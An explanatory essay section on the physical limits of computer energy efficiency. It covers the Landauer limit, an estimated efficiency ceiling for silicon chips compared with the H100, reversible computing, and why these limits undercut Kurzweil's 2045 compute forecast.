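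### The Landauer limit

Physicists have also asked how little energy any computer could use. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing a bit must release some heat, whatever the computer is made of.

Imagine a box with a wall in the middle and a single gas molecule inside. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means making it 0 without knowing what it was. One way is to remove the wall and push the molecule into the left half with a piston. A single molecule in a volume $v$ exerts a pressure of $k_BT/v$, so halving the volume $V$ slowly at a constant temperature takes the work

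$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V}\frac{k_BT}{v}\,dv = k_BT\ln 2.$$

The molecule ends up with the same energy as before, so all of this work leaves the box as heat, about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. (Ho and colleagues give $4 \times 10^{-21}$, which leaves out the factor $\ln 2$.) No method can release less heat on average, because erasure turns two possible states into one. This lowers the bit's entropy by $k_B \ln 2$, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

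Cooling doesn't get around the limit. Erasing a bit at 4 degrees above absolute zero takes about 70 times less energy than at room temperature, but an ideal refrigerator uses exactly the energy saved to move the heat back to room temperature.

The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for one operation on 16-bit numbers, some 250 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Nvidia's newer B200 uses about 0.45 picojoules. Comparing these figures with the limit exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single operation involves hundreds of bits and a switch that used only the Landauer energy would be too unreliable to use. Heat can flip a stored bit with a probability of roughly $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $E$ is the energy barrier holding it in place. With a barrier of $k_BT\ln 2$, that probability is one half. For a chip with 80 billion transistors to make less than one such error a day, the barrier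 has to be about 80 times higher.

### How far ordinary chips can still improve

Ho and colleagues estimated a practical ceiling for ordinary chips. They divided the energy of one 4-bit operation into the part that switches transistors and the part that charges wires:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L\,L\,N\,V^2.$$

They did not assume one value for each quantity but gave each a range and drew many random combinations.

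| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy lost per transistor switch, $Q_S$ | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Transistors switched, $N_T$, and wires charged, $N$ | 30 to 3,000 each |
| Capacitance of a wire, $C_L$ | 0.02 to 0.2 nanofarads per metre |
| Average length of a wire, $L$ | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage, $V$ | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The central result is $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about 16 times the energy, so this corresponds to $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

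The result depends heavily on the ranges. If every value is at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, wires and transistors use about the same energy, so perfecting the transistor alone would at most halve the total. Cutting the voltage from the highest value to the lowest, 0.1 volts, would reduce the energy used in the wires 36-fold. But at 0.1 volts even an ideal transistor passes only about 46 times more current when it is on than when it is off, which makes reliable circuits difficult. The ceiling is lower if gates can never be 2.5 nanometres apart, as the estimate for the shortest wires assumes. The IRDS industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects a distance of 38 nanometres for 2037.

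Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* gives a range of $6 \times 10^{13}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule at 16 bits, or 43 to about 1,070 times the H100's efficiency. The next table converts these figures into years at two rates of improvement. The faster rate, 40 percent a year, comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave about the same rate in 2026. The slower rate is a doubling every 2.7 years, which Ho and colleagues quote for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic.

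| Improvement over the H100 | Ceiling reached at 40% a year | Ceiling reached at a doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 43-fold | 2033 | 2037 |
| 207-fold | 2038 | 2043 |
| 1,070-fold | 2043 | 2049 |

Progress would probably slow before these dates, because the last improvements tend to be the hardest. Koomey also expects that switches can shrink further, but warns that the industry would have to change its technology, organisation and business models to benefit.

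A ceiling on efficiency eventually also limits compute per dollar. Ho and colleagues put the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000 and calculate that its electricity costs about $3,000 over five years. If chips became free but no more efficient, computing would get only 11 times cheaper. With the 207-fold gain in efficiency as well, it could get about 2,300 times cheaper, which is 11 doublings of compute per dollar. Cheaper electricity would reduce the cost further.

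The ceiling applies only to digital silicon chips that separate memory from logic and turn nearly all their switching energy into heat. Ho and colleagues excluded computing with light, analog circuits, computing in memory and nanotubes, so most candidates for a sixth paradigm could in principle exceed the ceiling. Only reversible computing could also get below the Landauer limit.

### Computing without erasing

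Ordinary logic erases information. When an AND gate gives 0, its inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits on unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the first two.

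A computer built from such gates soon fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would produce the heat the gates were meant to avoid. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that the computer can clear these results without erasing them. It copies the final answer into blank memory and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the intermediate results to their starting values. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes extra memory.

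The circuits must also stop wasting the energy they use to move charge. An ordinary chip connects each wire abruptly to the supply and later drains it to ground, which turns all the stored energy into heat. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually and then takes the charge back. If charging a capacitance $C$ through a resistance $R$ takes a time $T$ much longer than $RC$, the loss is about

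$$E_{\text{loss}} \approx \frac{RC}{T}\,CV^2.$$

Making each step take ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth, but transistors also leak for longer, which limits the gain.

At today's prices, the saving in electricity isn't worth the loss of speed. If chips run at a tenth of the speed, a buyer needs ten times as many to do the same work. For the H100, the electricity bill would fall from $3,000 to $300, but the hardware bill would rise from $30,000 to $300,000. Running chips more slowly saves money only when the electricity costs more than the chips.

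Reversible computing looks more useful in layered chips, where heat is the main limit. A layer that runs at a tenth of the speed does a tenth of the work but gives off only a hundredth of the heat. One hundred such layers would produce as much heat as a single fast one and do ten times the work. But the layers would have to be cheap, and no one can yet make even ten layers of fast logic.

The British start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of its switching energy with a resonator, a circuit in which charge swings back and forth. The chip contained simple test circuits, not a processor. Ho and colleagues point out that designers would also have to thoroughly redesign ordinary chips, because signals in a reversible circuit have to arrive in sync.

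### Whether the limits are far away

Kurzweil accepts that physics limits computation but thinks the limits are too distant to matter this century. That is reasonable at the measured rate of growth. If compute per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy about $10^{18}$ calculations per second in 2045. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit on energy efficiency, a machine that fast would use about 210 watts for 4-bit arithmetic. Five years of electricity would then cost nearly as much as the machine, so energy would only be starting to limit growth.

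Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy $10^{26}$ calculations per second in 2045. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, at the Landauer limit, the machine would give off about 290 kilowatts, and its electricity would cost more than the machine within two days. The machines he expected the world to buy in a single year would together use about fifteen times as much power as humanity now gets from all sources. At the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated, one $1,000 machine would need 21 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors.

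Kurzweil knew of this problem, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he proposed reversible computing as the answer. His forecast therefore depends on a technology that has yet to produce a working commercial processor, and that would have to be both fast and extremely cheap. Reversible circuits save energy by charging slowly, so they waste more of it when they run faster.

The other candidates have also developed more slowly than the transistor, which went from its invention in 1947 to commercial computers in about ten years. Researchers built the first nanotube transistors in 1998, and 28 years later the best nanotube chip comes from a process two decades behind the leading factories. Nanotubes also face a stronger competitor than the hot, unreliable vacuum tubes that the early transistor replaced, because silicon has had sixty years of investment and is still improving. A new device has to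 match chips with billions of nearly perfect transistors before anyone gains by switching.

Manufacturing may therefore constrain a successor to silicon more than the limits Kurzweil had in mind. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews limits in manufacturing, design effort and algorithms as well as in energy and space. Nanotubes and atom-thin sheets violate no law of physics, but factories can't yet make them well enough. The demonstrations closest to production use existing silicon factories, and nanotubes may first reach customers as extra layers on a silicon chip.
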